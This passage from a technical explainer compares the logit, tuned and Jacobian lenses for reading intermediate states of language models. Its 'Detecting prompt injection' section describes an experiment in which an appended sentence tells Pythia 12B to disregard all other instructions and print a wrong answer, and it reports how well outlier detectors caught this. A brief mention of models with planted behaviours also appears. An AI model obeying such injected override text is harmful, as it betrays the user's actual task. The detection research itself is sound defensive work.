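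For GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, the lens's bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens's average probability for a token is about a sixteenth of the model's, taking the geometric mean over the tokens the model predicts. By the same measure, the final predictions of two models of very different sizes were much closer. Those of the smallest Pythia model tested, with 160 million parameters, had a bias of only 0.0068 bits relative to those of Pythia 12B.

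The logit lens misreads intermediate states partly because it ignores what the later blocks add, and their average contribution may be far from zero. In the toy model, the last block adds (5, 0). If it did so for every text, a readout taken before that block would give "Paris" too low a score at every position. Adding this constant to the intermediate state before the readout would remove the error, whatever the text.

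Belrose and colleagues object to describing a series of readouts as a model gradually changing its mind, because a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction that someone else can predict. Anyone who knew the lens's bias could bet against its early readouts and expect to profit. This is a good reason not to call the readouts beliefs, but they may still be informative, because a reader can correct for a consistent bias.

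The structure of W_U hints at which tokens benefit. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each with a singular value that measures how strongly a step in that direction changes the logits. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found that one singular value in Llama 2 13B was far larger than the rest, and that its direction closely followed how often tokens occur in text. A small error along that direction could raise or lower the logits of all the common tokens together.

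Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, saw a similar pattern in Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. When they applied the logit lens to text embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a whole text, the top tokens were mostly frequent words that revealed little about the text. They then built a vector for an "average" token from word frequencies and removed one singular direction at a time. Removing directions with the largest or smallest singular values changed the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens the most.

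These embeddings came from the final layer, so drift between layers can't explain the result. But combining the states of a whole text into one vector may itself favour common words, and the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is in a single intermediate state.

### Content that barely affects the logits

A state can contain information that later blocks use but that barely affects the readout. Suppose the toy model's states had a third coordinate and every row of W_U had a zero in that position. The states (3, 4, 5) and (3, 4, −5) would give identical readouts, with "London" at 54%, but the next block could still add to "Paris" when the third coordinate is positive and to "London" when it is negative. "London" would have 58% if the third coordinate were zero. A nonzero value lowers that slightly because it makes the state longer, so normalisation shrinks the other two coordinates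 more.

In a real model, some directions barely affect the logits. Cancedda defined the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values as the dark subspace, which is 256 of 5,120 dimensions in Llama 2 13B. Removing this part of the residual stream after an early layer made the model's predictions much worse.

The main reason was that the first token acted as an attention sink. The weights that an attention head gives to different positions must add up to one, so a head with no useful information to retrieve puts most of its weight on a position where this does little harm, called an attention sink. In Llama 2 13B, the fourth block's MLP makes the first token a sink by adding a very long vector that is almost entirely dark, meaning that it has little effect on the output head. The readout at that position can therefore miss nearly everything the state contains. Sun and colleagues found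 that massive activations first appear at the same layer in this model.

Cancedda also swapped the dark parts of states between different texts. This left the first token unchanged and did no special damage. He concluded that the dark subspace exists mainly for attention sinks.

Newer experiments suggest it does more. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B sequences of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again, which models normally copy almost perfectly. They swapped the dark parts between sequences in four neighbouring layers at a time, again leaving the first token alone, and copying accuracy fell by up to 95%. As a control, they swapped directions from the middle of the spectrum, chosen to damage the prediction of ordinary text equally, and copying stayed largely intact.

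They then used questions with a passage whose answer contradicts real-world knowledge. Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases. After they shuffled the dark parts between positions in layers 20 to 23, this fell to 22%, compared with 81% for the control. When questions about cities came without a passage, accuracy fell only from 100% to 99%. The dark parts therefore seem to matter for using the given text and much less for recalling facts. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where preference for the passage's answer fell from 83% to 65%.

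The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Cancedda measured the average error on ordinary text, and Kuleshova and colleagues also found that their swaps had little effect on it in most layers. A model can lose much of its ability to copy without that average changing much. This may also be relevant to the "plasma" example in *interpreting GPT*, where a word that GPT-2 was about to copy stayed low in the readouts until the last layers. However, nobody has shown that GPT-2 held the word in a dark direction.

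An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that information is absent. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gives an example from versions of a 16-layer OLMo model with planted behaviours such as "ItalianFood" and "MilitarySubmarine". At layer 7, the logit lens gave relevant tokens a probability no higher than the noise in nearly every case. But activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states, performed well at the same layer.

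The model's vocabulary also limits what a readout can show. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models convert words from one script to another, uses Llama 2 13B for its main illustration because that model's vocabulary has whole tokens for characters in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Llama 3 splits these characters into bytes, so its readouts contain fragments that are hard to interpret even if the state represents the character clearly.

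### The models on which the lens failed

The best-known failures concern models released between 2021 and 2022. Belrose and colleagues reported these results in 2023:

| Model | Result with the logit lens |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Works reasonably well |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | No interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32 |
| BLOOM 560M | Very high probability for the input token at many layers and positions |
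| OPT-125M | Input token often ranked first in more than half of the layers |
| Pythia, GPT-NeoX-20B | Usable, but less accurate than the trained correction |

In 2021, nostalgebraist introduced a variant of the logit lens that sends the intermediate state through the model's last block before applying the output head. It helped only partly with GPT-Neo, so the last block alone doesn't account for the unreadable layers.

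Tied embeddings, where the embedding and unembedding share one matrix, can't fully explain why the lens works on GPT-2, as is often suggested, because GPT-Neo-2.7B also has them and the lens works poorly there. Tying might even contribute to the results for BLOOM and OPT, because a shared matrix tends to give a high score to a token's own embedding. The input token can therefore stay on top for as long as much of its embedding remains in the stream.

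Lopardo and colleagues tested how tying affects early layers by comparing two versions of OLMo-1B, one with tied embeddings and one with separate embeddings. For each layer, they trained a correction and measured the remaining KL divergence between the corrected readout and the final prediction. At the input, the divergence was about 9.2 bits for the tied version and 7.0 bits for the other, and the gap narrowed in later layers. They found the same pattern comparing GPT-Neo with Pythia, and Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-8B.

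They attribute this to training, in which the output side influences a shared matrix more than the input side does. The tied matrix resembled the untied model's output matrix (cosine similarity 0.72 after the best linear map) more than its input matrix (0.53). The first blocks therefore receive embeddings that are better suited to prediction than to further processing. But the two OLMo models were trained on different versions of the data, and the Qwen3 models differ in size. The measurements also concern corrected readouts, so they don't show whether tying makes the plain logit lens better or worse.

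According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), among newer models, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 tie their input and output embeddings, while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 don't.

How well the lens works on newer models seems to depend on the layer and the task. Gurgurov and colleagues measured only the last ten layers of each model, where they had found coherent readouts. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can help explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with trained corrections on 100 yes-or-no questions, and its results changed little. This check was exploratory and used a single training run. It also measured only the difference between a positive and a negative label, which a bias that raises both equally would not change.

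## The tuned lens and other learned maps

A researcher can correct some of the output head's errors on intermediate states by learning a map that makes those states more like final states, then applying the output head to the result. Belrose and colleagues developed the best-known method of this kind, the tuned lens.

### One affine map per layer

The tuned lens has a matrix A_l and a vector b_l for each layer l, and applies them to the state before the final normalisation:

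```
TunedLens_l(h_l) = W_U · Norm_final(A_l · h_l + b_l)
```

Belrose and colleagues call each pair of A_l and b_l a translator. It is an affine map, which means it multiplies by a matrix, A_l, and then adds a constant vector, b_l. The matrix can undo representational drift between layer l and the last layer. The vector can supply the average of what the later blocks add, which the logit lens treats as zero.

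In the toy model from the earlier sections, suppose one layer holds the state (3, 4) in rotated form, as (4, −3). The logit lens then gives "Paris" a probability of 72%. Rotating the state back to (3, 4) with a matrix changes the top prediction to "London", at 55.6%. If the last block adds (5, 0) on every text, training can set b_l to (5, 0) too. The output head then receives (8, 4) and gives "Paris" 63.5%. This readout matches the model's output exactly, but it doesn't show that "London" was the top prediction until the last block.

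### Training

The researcher freezes the model, so that its weights can't change, and runs ordinary text through it. Each translator starts as the identity matrix and a zero vector, which leave the state as it is. An untrained tuned lens is therefore the same as the logit lens, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes using this as a check on the code. Training then adjusts A_l and b_l to reduce the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the readout:

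```
loss_l = average over tokens of KL( p_L ‖ softmax(TunedLens_l(h_l)) )
```

The text needs no labels, because the target is the model's own prediction. If the model assigns "Paris" a probability of 63.5% and "London" 33.8%, the translator learns to reproduce both probabilities, even if the text continues with "London". Belrose and colleagues chose this target because a probe trained on correct answers can learn things that the model never learned.

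Where validation data from a model's original training was available, the tuned lens translators were trained on one part of it and evaluated on another. GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public validation data, so the Pile, a large open collection of text, was used instead. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Training a full set of translators for one model took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics cards.

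Keeping the model's own unembedding matrix makes the lens much smaller. For the smallest GPT-2, each layer's translator has 590,592 weights, whereas a new unembedding matrix would have 38.6 million. Belrose and colleagues also tried training new matrices, but these needed many more steps and larger batches, and their predictions were often worse.

### Perplexity and transfer

Belrose and colleagues scored each readout by its perplexity on the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability, so a value of 20 means the predictions are as uncertain as a choice between 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of every Pythia model and of GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less between models. It also gave readable predictions for the early layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens gives none.

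Belrose and colleagues also tested both lenses on BLOOM 560M with the model's last block kept in place, as in nostalgebraist's 2021 variant. The tuned lens had the lower perplexity with or without that block, so it corrects errors that the last block doesn't.

A translator usually works on neighbouring layers too. In Pythia 12B, applying one to a nearby layer increased cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, only slightly. Translators did worse when moved from a layer with the two very high-variance dimensions to a layer without them than when moved the other way, presumably because they had learned to rely on those dimensions.

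Translators trained on one model can also work on a fine-tuned version of it. Belrose and colleagues combined LLaMA 13B's translators with the unembedding matrix of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. On text similar to LLaMA's training data, this lens's divergence from Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On a set of chat conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. Reusing translators could spare researchers from training a new lens for every fine-tuned version, but this result covers only one pair of models, and heavier fine-tuning might change the intermediate states more.

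### Detecting prompt injection

A prompt injection is text meant to make a model ignore its instructions. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B questions from nine tasks, with and without an added sentence telling it to disregard all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the log-probability of every possible answer at every layer for each prompt, then trained two standard outlier detectors on the records from normal prompts only.

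They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For comparison, they used a method without a lens, which measures how far a middle-layer state is from the usual states in that layer. The table shows the better of the two detectors for each lens.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle-layer distance | Model's score, normal → injected |
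|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |
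| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |

The tuned lens beat the logit lens on most tasks, but the middle-layer distance did at least as well as the tuned lens on eight of the nine tasks. So the readouts change under attack, but a detector can work without them. Every attack used the same sentence, with only the wrong answer changed, so the results are weak evidence about attackers who vary their wording.

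### Causal basis extraction

A trained probe can give good predictions by using features that the model itself ignores. To test whether the tuned lens does this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that most affect the lens and then removes them from the model. It defines the influence of a direction v on the lens as:

```
influence(v) = average over states of KL( lens(h) ‖ lens(h without v) )
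```

"Without v" means replacing the component of h along v with its average over the dataset. The average is safer than zero because setting a component to zero can ruin the predictions even when it carries almost no information about the text, as with the massive activations in Llama 2 7B.

The method searches for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. The researchers then average out each direction in the model's own state at that layer, run the remaining blocks and measure how much the final output changes. The search is slow because it must find the directions one at a time.

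At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Belrose and colleagues found no direction that strongly affected the lens but not the model. The model was sensitive to more directions than the lens was, and even those with almost no influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. This fits the evidence that intermediate states contain information that later blocks use but that barely affects the output head's predictions when it is applied to those states directly.

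Removing a direction might change the readout and the output by equal amounts but in opposite ways, such as by making "dog" more likely in the readout and less likely in the output. Belrose and colleagues therefore ran another test on Pythia 160M. They took the ten most influential directions at each layer, replaced the state's values along them with values from another text, and compared the resulting changes in the readout's and the output's probabilities. The changes agreed more in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

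### Maps with other inputs and targets

Learned maps can also predict a later layer's state instead of the next token. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din et al., 2023), published at about the same time as the tuned lens, does this with linear shortcuts from earlier layers. Such a map has to match the whole vector, including directions that hardly affect the logits, whereas a tuned lens translator only has to get the probabilities right.

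*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) lists two more variants. Sakarvadia and colleagues (2023) trained maps that predict tokens from the output of a single attention head instead of the whole state. Future Lens, by Pal and colleagues (2023), takes the state at one position and predicts the tokens several positions later.

A researcher can also apply a layer's translator to the output of a single head. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) multiplies a head's output by A_l and then by the answer token's row of W_U. The vector b_l adds the same amount for every position in the text, so it drops out when the method compares positions. A head still gets a low score if its output points towards the answer only after a later MLP has processed it. A single head's output is also an unusual input for the translator, which was trained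 on whole states.

### How much the correction helps

How much a tuned lens helps depends on the model and the kind of input. Oskin trained a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters, built from units intended to be easy to interpret. In a single training run, decoding accuracy in the middle layers was about 0.05 to 0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a tuned lens. In other cases the choice of lens makes little difference, as in the exploratory check from *Surrogate Fidelity*, which covered only a few depths.

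With images, the correction can make the readouts worse. *LatentLens* (2026) tested four combinations of a language model and an image encoder, and measured the share of readouts at image positions that were interpretable. The tuned lens raised this share by 1.8 percentage points for LLaMA3 with SigLIP and lowered it for the other three. With OLMo and CLIP, it helped in the early layers, but in layers 24 to 31 the share fell by 31 to 44 points. The training target may be the cause, since the token that a model predicts after a piece of an image need not describe that piece.

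### Does a trained lens skip ahead?

The main objection to the tuned lens is that a map trained to match the final answer can perform part of the later layers' computation. Suppose a prompt describes a planet without naming it and asks for its colour. Halfway through the model, the state has one direction for "the answer is a colour" and another for "Mars", and later layers combine the two into "red".

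An affine map can produce the same answer by adding up scores. Say the colour direction adds 1 to the logits of "red" and "blue", and the Mars direction adds 1 to the logits of "red" and "two" (Mars has two moons). "Red" then has a logit of 2, while "blue" and "two" each have 1, so among these three tokens "red" gets 58%. Training favours such scores because they bring the lens's readout closer to the model's final prediction. The lens would then show "red" before the model had computed it.

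Training on the model's own predictions doesn't prevent this. It keeps the lens from learning facts that are nowhere in the model, but the lens can still learn the link between Mars and red, because the later layers contain that link and the lens is trained to match their output. Causal basis extraction wouldn't reveal the problem either. Removing the Mars direction would make "red" less likely in both the readout and the model's output, so the two would agree even if the lens had reached the answer many blocks before the model did.

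*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the tuned lens with the logit lens on a two-step prompt. The intermediate result is "Mars" and the answer is "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens showed both "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. These layer numbers are probably percentages of the model's depth, since Barez and colleagues describe the paper's main range as 38–92% of depth.

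Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens picks up early signs of what kind of token the answer will be and shows the most likely token of that kind. One prompt can't confirm this, but repeating the test with a blue planet would show whether the early "red" depended on Mars.

They also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The tuned lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering these concepts. It recovered almost none in two of the sets, where the next token at the tested position was a full stop or a line break. This failure follows from its training, because a lens trained to predict the next token should show that token there.

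They also found that removing b_l in layers 0 to 33 made the tuned lens's readouts almost identical to those of the logit lens. At those depths, the tuned lens predicted the output better only because it added the same vector to the state, whatever the text. A constant can lower perplexity just by making common tokens more likely, so lower perplexity in these layers doesn't show that the tuned lens has extracted more information from the state.

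In defense of the tuned lens, predicting the output is its stated purpose. The Tuned Lens software documentation describes the readout as the best prediction that can be made from the intermediate state. By that standard, "red" at layer 38 is correct, because a suitable affine map could already predict the answer from the state. But as a readout of what the model had worked out by layer 38, "red" may well be wrong and "Mars" would be better. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* makes a similar distinction, saying that a lens tests how accessible a prediction is but can't by itself identify the layers that compute it.

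Some evidence suggests that the tuned lens does more than anticipate the final answer. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes an experiment with sequences from an artificial random process whose correct probabilities were known. Tuned-lens readouts from early and middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's own output was. The lens had no access to the correct probabilities, so the paper concludes that the model had made a better prediction in those layers and that later layers moved away from it. This is plausible, but a simple map can also get closer to the correct probabilities by failing to reproduce the model's errors.

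Oskin's main example shows why this issue matters. His model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The logit lens shows signs of this only in layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens shows "worst" at layer 3 and "opposite" at layer 5. Oskin concludes that the tuned lens makes the relevant computation visible about six layers earlier. But "worst" is the model's final answer, so the tuned lens may have supplied it. "Opposite" is better evidence because the model never outputs it here. The comparison also favours the tuned lens because its readouts come from whichever position was most relevant at each step, while the logit lens readouts always come from the last position.

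Restricting what a lens can learn can show how much the lens itself contributes. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) does this for small models whose states have 192 numbers. A full affine map has 37,056 weights per layer, and the most restricted version has 6,336. In these models, the restriction mainly changed how readable the facts were in early layers. It had little effect on when they became almost fully readable, moving the depth at which the readout reached 95% of its final value by at most 0.23 layers.

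## The Jacobian lens and its variants

The tuned lens learns the map that best predicts the model's output, so its readouts can show an answer before the model has computed it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also puts a matrix before the output head, but its matrix is an average of derivatives and isn't trained to match the model's output. These derivatives measure how much the final states change when an intermediate state changes slightly. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

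### How the lens works

Suppose a researcher increases one coordinate of h_l by a tiny amount and lets the rest of the forward pass run. Every coordinate of the final state may change a little in response. The Jacobian matrix lists these responses: the entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final state per unit of change in coordinate j of h_l. Attention also carries the change to later positions, so there is a separate Jacobian for every source position t and every target position t' from t onwards. The J-lens averages them all:

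```
J_l = average of ∂h_L(t') / ∂h_l(t)  over prompts, positions t and positions t' ≥ t

JLens_l(h_l) = softmax( W_U · Norm_final(J_l · h_l) )
```

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians across 1,000 prompts that resembled pretraining text to get one square matrix, J_l, per layer. If J_l is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. Using the logit lens therefore means assuming that a change in the middle of the network reaches the output unaltered.

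In the toy model from the earlier sections, suppose a layer holds the state (3, 4) in rotated form, as (4, −3), and the later blocks rotate it back. The first final coordinate is minus the second coordinate of h_l, and the second final coordinate is the first coordinate of h_l, so the Jacobian has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying (4, −3) by the Jacobian gives (3, 4), and the output head ranks "London" first at 55.6%, whereas the logit lens gave "Paris" 72%.

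If the last block also adds (5, 0) on every text, the Jacobian stays the same, because this constant doesn't depend on h_l. The J-lens still shows "London", while a tuned lens would learn the constant and show "Paris". The J-lens corrects for representational drift but omits whatever the later blocks add regardless of h_l.

Automatic differentiation, the same machinery that trains the model, computes the derivatives one row at a time:

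```
for each prompt:
    run the model once, keeping h_l and h_L at every position
    for each coordinate i of the final state:
        G = gradient of the sum over t' of h_L(t')[i], with respect to h_l
        add the average of G over positions t to row i of J_l
divide J_l by the number of prompts
```

Each row of the Jacobian needs a backward pass from the end of the network to the chosen layer. A model with a width of 5,120 needs 5,120 backward passes per prompt, although many of them can run in parallel. Researchers fit the lens once per model, and each readout then takes one extra matrix multiplication.

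This procedure sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that Anthropic's reference code also sums them. If every pair of positions counts equally and all prompts have the same length, the difference only rescales J_l · h_l, and the final normalisation removes that scaling. The reference code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, because they act as attention sinks and have unusual statistics.

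### Why the average matters

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the words that a direction generally makes the model more likely to produce and how the model uses that direction on that particular prompt. Averaging over many prompts keeps the general effect and mostly cancels the prompt-specific one.

Suppose the toy model's states had a third coordinate. For each unit of it, the later blocks add 2 to the "Paris" coordinate in half of all prompts and subtract 2 in the other half. Based on a single prompt, the third coordinate would seem to stand for "Paris" or its opposite, but its average effect across prompts is zero, so it doesn't affect the J-lens readout. If the later blocks added 2 in every prompt, the average would be 2, and the third coordinate would raise "Paris" in the readout.

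The same averaging limits what the lens can show. In the first case, the third coordinate strongly affects the output on every prompt but doesn't appear in the readout at all. The J-lens finds content the model is disposed to put into words across many contexts, so it can miss a direction whose meaning depends on the context, even if that direction is just as important to the result.

Averaging preserves some directions better than others. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Ostrow and colleagues showed that the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts.

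### Comparisons and ablations

The J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers. They diverge in earlier layers, where the J-lens gives readable results at some depths where the logit lens doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues still found the logit lens quite useful, since it picked up much of the same content, though somewhat less reliably. They ranked both above the tuned lens for studying unspoken intermediate steps.

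They also tried counting only effects at the source position itself, holding attention patterns fixed while computing the derivatives, and using fewer prompts. Their qualitative results held under each change, but the choice of positions affected the scores.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses from outside experts invited by Anthropic. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, notes there that versions of the lens restricted to a single position only mildly outperformed the logit lens on the original paper's evaluations, so most of the gain came from including future positions.

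Nanda explains this with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model already retrieves facts about him, such as basketball and Chicago, before later words determine which are relevant. "Basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan", so a lens that considers only the next token probably won't show it. The word is likely a few positions later, and the derivative from "Jordan" to those positions captures this.

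The scores may understate the benefit of the correction at a single position. Gurnee and colleagues found that even the restricted lens looked better than the logit lens in the middle of the network. The evaluations don't measure this advantage well, because the intermediate concepts are usually still present in late layers, where the logit lens can also read them.

The lens needs far fewer than 1,000 prompts. In the paper's ablations, as Nanda describes them, ten prompts work almost as well and even one gives respectable results. He reports fitting a lens for Qwen3.5-397B on four prompts in about an hour with eight H200 GPUs. That lens did reasonably well on his evaluations, although he did not check it closely.

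The lens is also useful only in some layers. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable, and in the last few layers they show the next token instead. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the middle layers showed words such as "fruit" and "thinking", and "orange" ranked first over a range of layers. The final layers showed "edly", the token that completes the word.

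### Replacing a spider with an ant

Each row of W_U · J_l, called a J-lens vector, is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. Researchers can use these vectors to change a state as well as read it. Barez and colleagues count this as an advantage over the logit lens and the tuned lens, which are used mainly for decoding.

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer takes two steps: the animal is a spider, and a spider has eight legs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens showed it in the middle layers. They then exchanged "spider" for "ant" inside the model:

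```
V     = [ v_spider  v_ant ]
c     = V⁺ · h
h_new = h + V · (swap(c) − c)
```

V has the two J-lens vectors as its columns, and its pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amount of each vector in the state, even when the two are not perpendicular. For example, if v_spider is (1, 0, 0), v_ant is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the state is (3.6, 0.8, 2), then the state contains 3 units of v_spider and 1 of v_ant. Swapping these amounts changes the state to (2.8, 2.4, 2). The third coordinate stays the same because both vectors are zero there.

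The researchers made this exchange at every token position and let the forward pass continue. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

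The swap might have worked only because the vector for "spider" partly overlaps with the vector for "8", so that swapping the animals also swaps part of the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers over different ranges of layers. If the overlap explained the result, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

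They also built a direction for each intermediate without the J-lens, by averaging states over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways and subtracting the average over all concepts. They split each direction into a combination of up to 25 J-lens vectors with positive weights, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 prompts, swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they also held the concept's J-lens components at their original values, swapping the remainder changed the answer as intended in 6% of trials.

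The exchange works less well as a general tool. In another test, they replaced one country, month, animal or number with another across 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language. The exchange succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Failures were more common where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout, and exchanges between numbers failed most often.

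A concept can also appear in the readouts without affecting the task. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" over the question. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" had appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all of these tasks, so its presence didn't show whether the model was using it.

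### The global workspace

The J-space is the set of states that can be written as weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, with positive weights. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow no more than 25 vectors. The J-space part of a state never accounted for more than 10% of its variance.

A high rank in the readout doesn't guarantee that a token belongs to this combination. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compares a concept's rank with its weight in the J-space and finds a rank correlation of only 0.24. The weight was exactly zero in 90.9% of states. The two measures need separate names, and a result about one may not apply to the other.

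Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space resembles the global workspace, which in one theory of the human brain is a limited store whose contents are available to many specialised processes at once. Their reason is that the model can report, deliberately change and reason with the J-space's contents, while much routine processing continues without them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, reply that the experiments don't fully establish ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Four other commentators, led by Patrick Butlin of Eleos AI Research, accept that some representations have a privileged role but aren't convinced that they form a single unified stream.

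### Derivatives and regression

The J-lens and the tuned lens both replace the later layers with a simple map, but Nanda's review explains why they should give different results. The tuned lens uses regression, which fits a map to examples, to predict what the final layer will probably contain when the model is representing basketball. That prediction includes everything that tends to accompany basketball, even if later layers have yet to compute it. The J-lens uses a derivative, which measures which outputs would become more likely if the model represented basketball slightly more strongly. The change is too small to set off new steps in the later layers, so the result should stay close to what the state already contains.

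This explains only part of the difference. On a prompt that asks for the colour of Mars, a later MLP may already be combining "Mars" with "colour", so slightly strengthening "Mars" would raise the score for "red". Averaging removes most of this effect, since few ordinary texts ask about the colour of Mars.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, seem at first to contradict Nanda. They treat the average of the later final states as a function f of the state h and use a known theorem by the statistician Charles Stein:

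```
average of ∂f/∂h  =  Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹      if h has a Gaussian distribution
```

The right-hand side is the slope that ordinary least-squares regression would find. So if the states followed a Gaussian distribution, averaging derivatives and fitting a linear regression would give the same matrix.

The theorem assumes that f depends on h alone, but a transformer's final state also depends on the states at other positions. The derivative holds those fixed, while a regression on h alone doesn't. Suppose the final score is h + z, where z comes from another position, h and z each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The derivative with respect to h is 1, but the regression slope is 1.8, even if h and z are Gaussian, because a high h usually comes with a high z. The regression slope therefore includes the effect of information from elsewhere in the text, so Nanda's distinction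 holds even where the theorem applies.

Yan and colleagues also derive two sources of error. A linear map can't reproduce the curvature of the later layers, and real states aren't exactly Gaussian, so the average derivative differs from the best linear fit. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output. Yan and colleagues suggest that the larger errors in early layers are why the J-lens fails there.

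### Nanda's replication and where he expects errors

Outside researchers can't repeat the main experiments on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. Nanda and two colleagues, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, fitted a lens to the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They used 25 texts of 128 tokens each and took derivatives of the states at the second-to-last layer. They left out the first four tokens of each text because those states were unusually large.

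They judged the core claims to hold, though the individual results varied:

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model names from a category | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| English concepts behind answers in other languages | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Correct spelling of a misspelled word | Replicated |
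| Unnamed concept that a passage suggests | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well on inspection |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always did better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Intermediate results in arithmetic | Failed |

The two-step result matters because it is the pattern Gurnee and colleagues' control was meant to rule out. Nanda describes how this pattern could arise if the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city". A model could then answer a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne by adding "French" and "capital", without first working out the country. Swapping the "France" direction would still change the answer, because it is part of the "Paris" direction.

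He thinks this may have happened on Qwen because its questions were too easy, and he still finds the evidence from Claude convincing. An arithmetic example from Opus 4.5 particularly impressed him. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout ranked 21 first, then 42 about eight percentage points of depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. The failed arithmetic test on Qwen doesn't refute the Claude result, because his team may have made mistakes and Qwen is a weaker model. But it leaves some of the most striking results without independent support.

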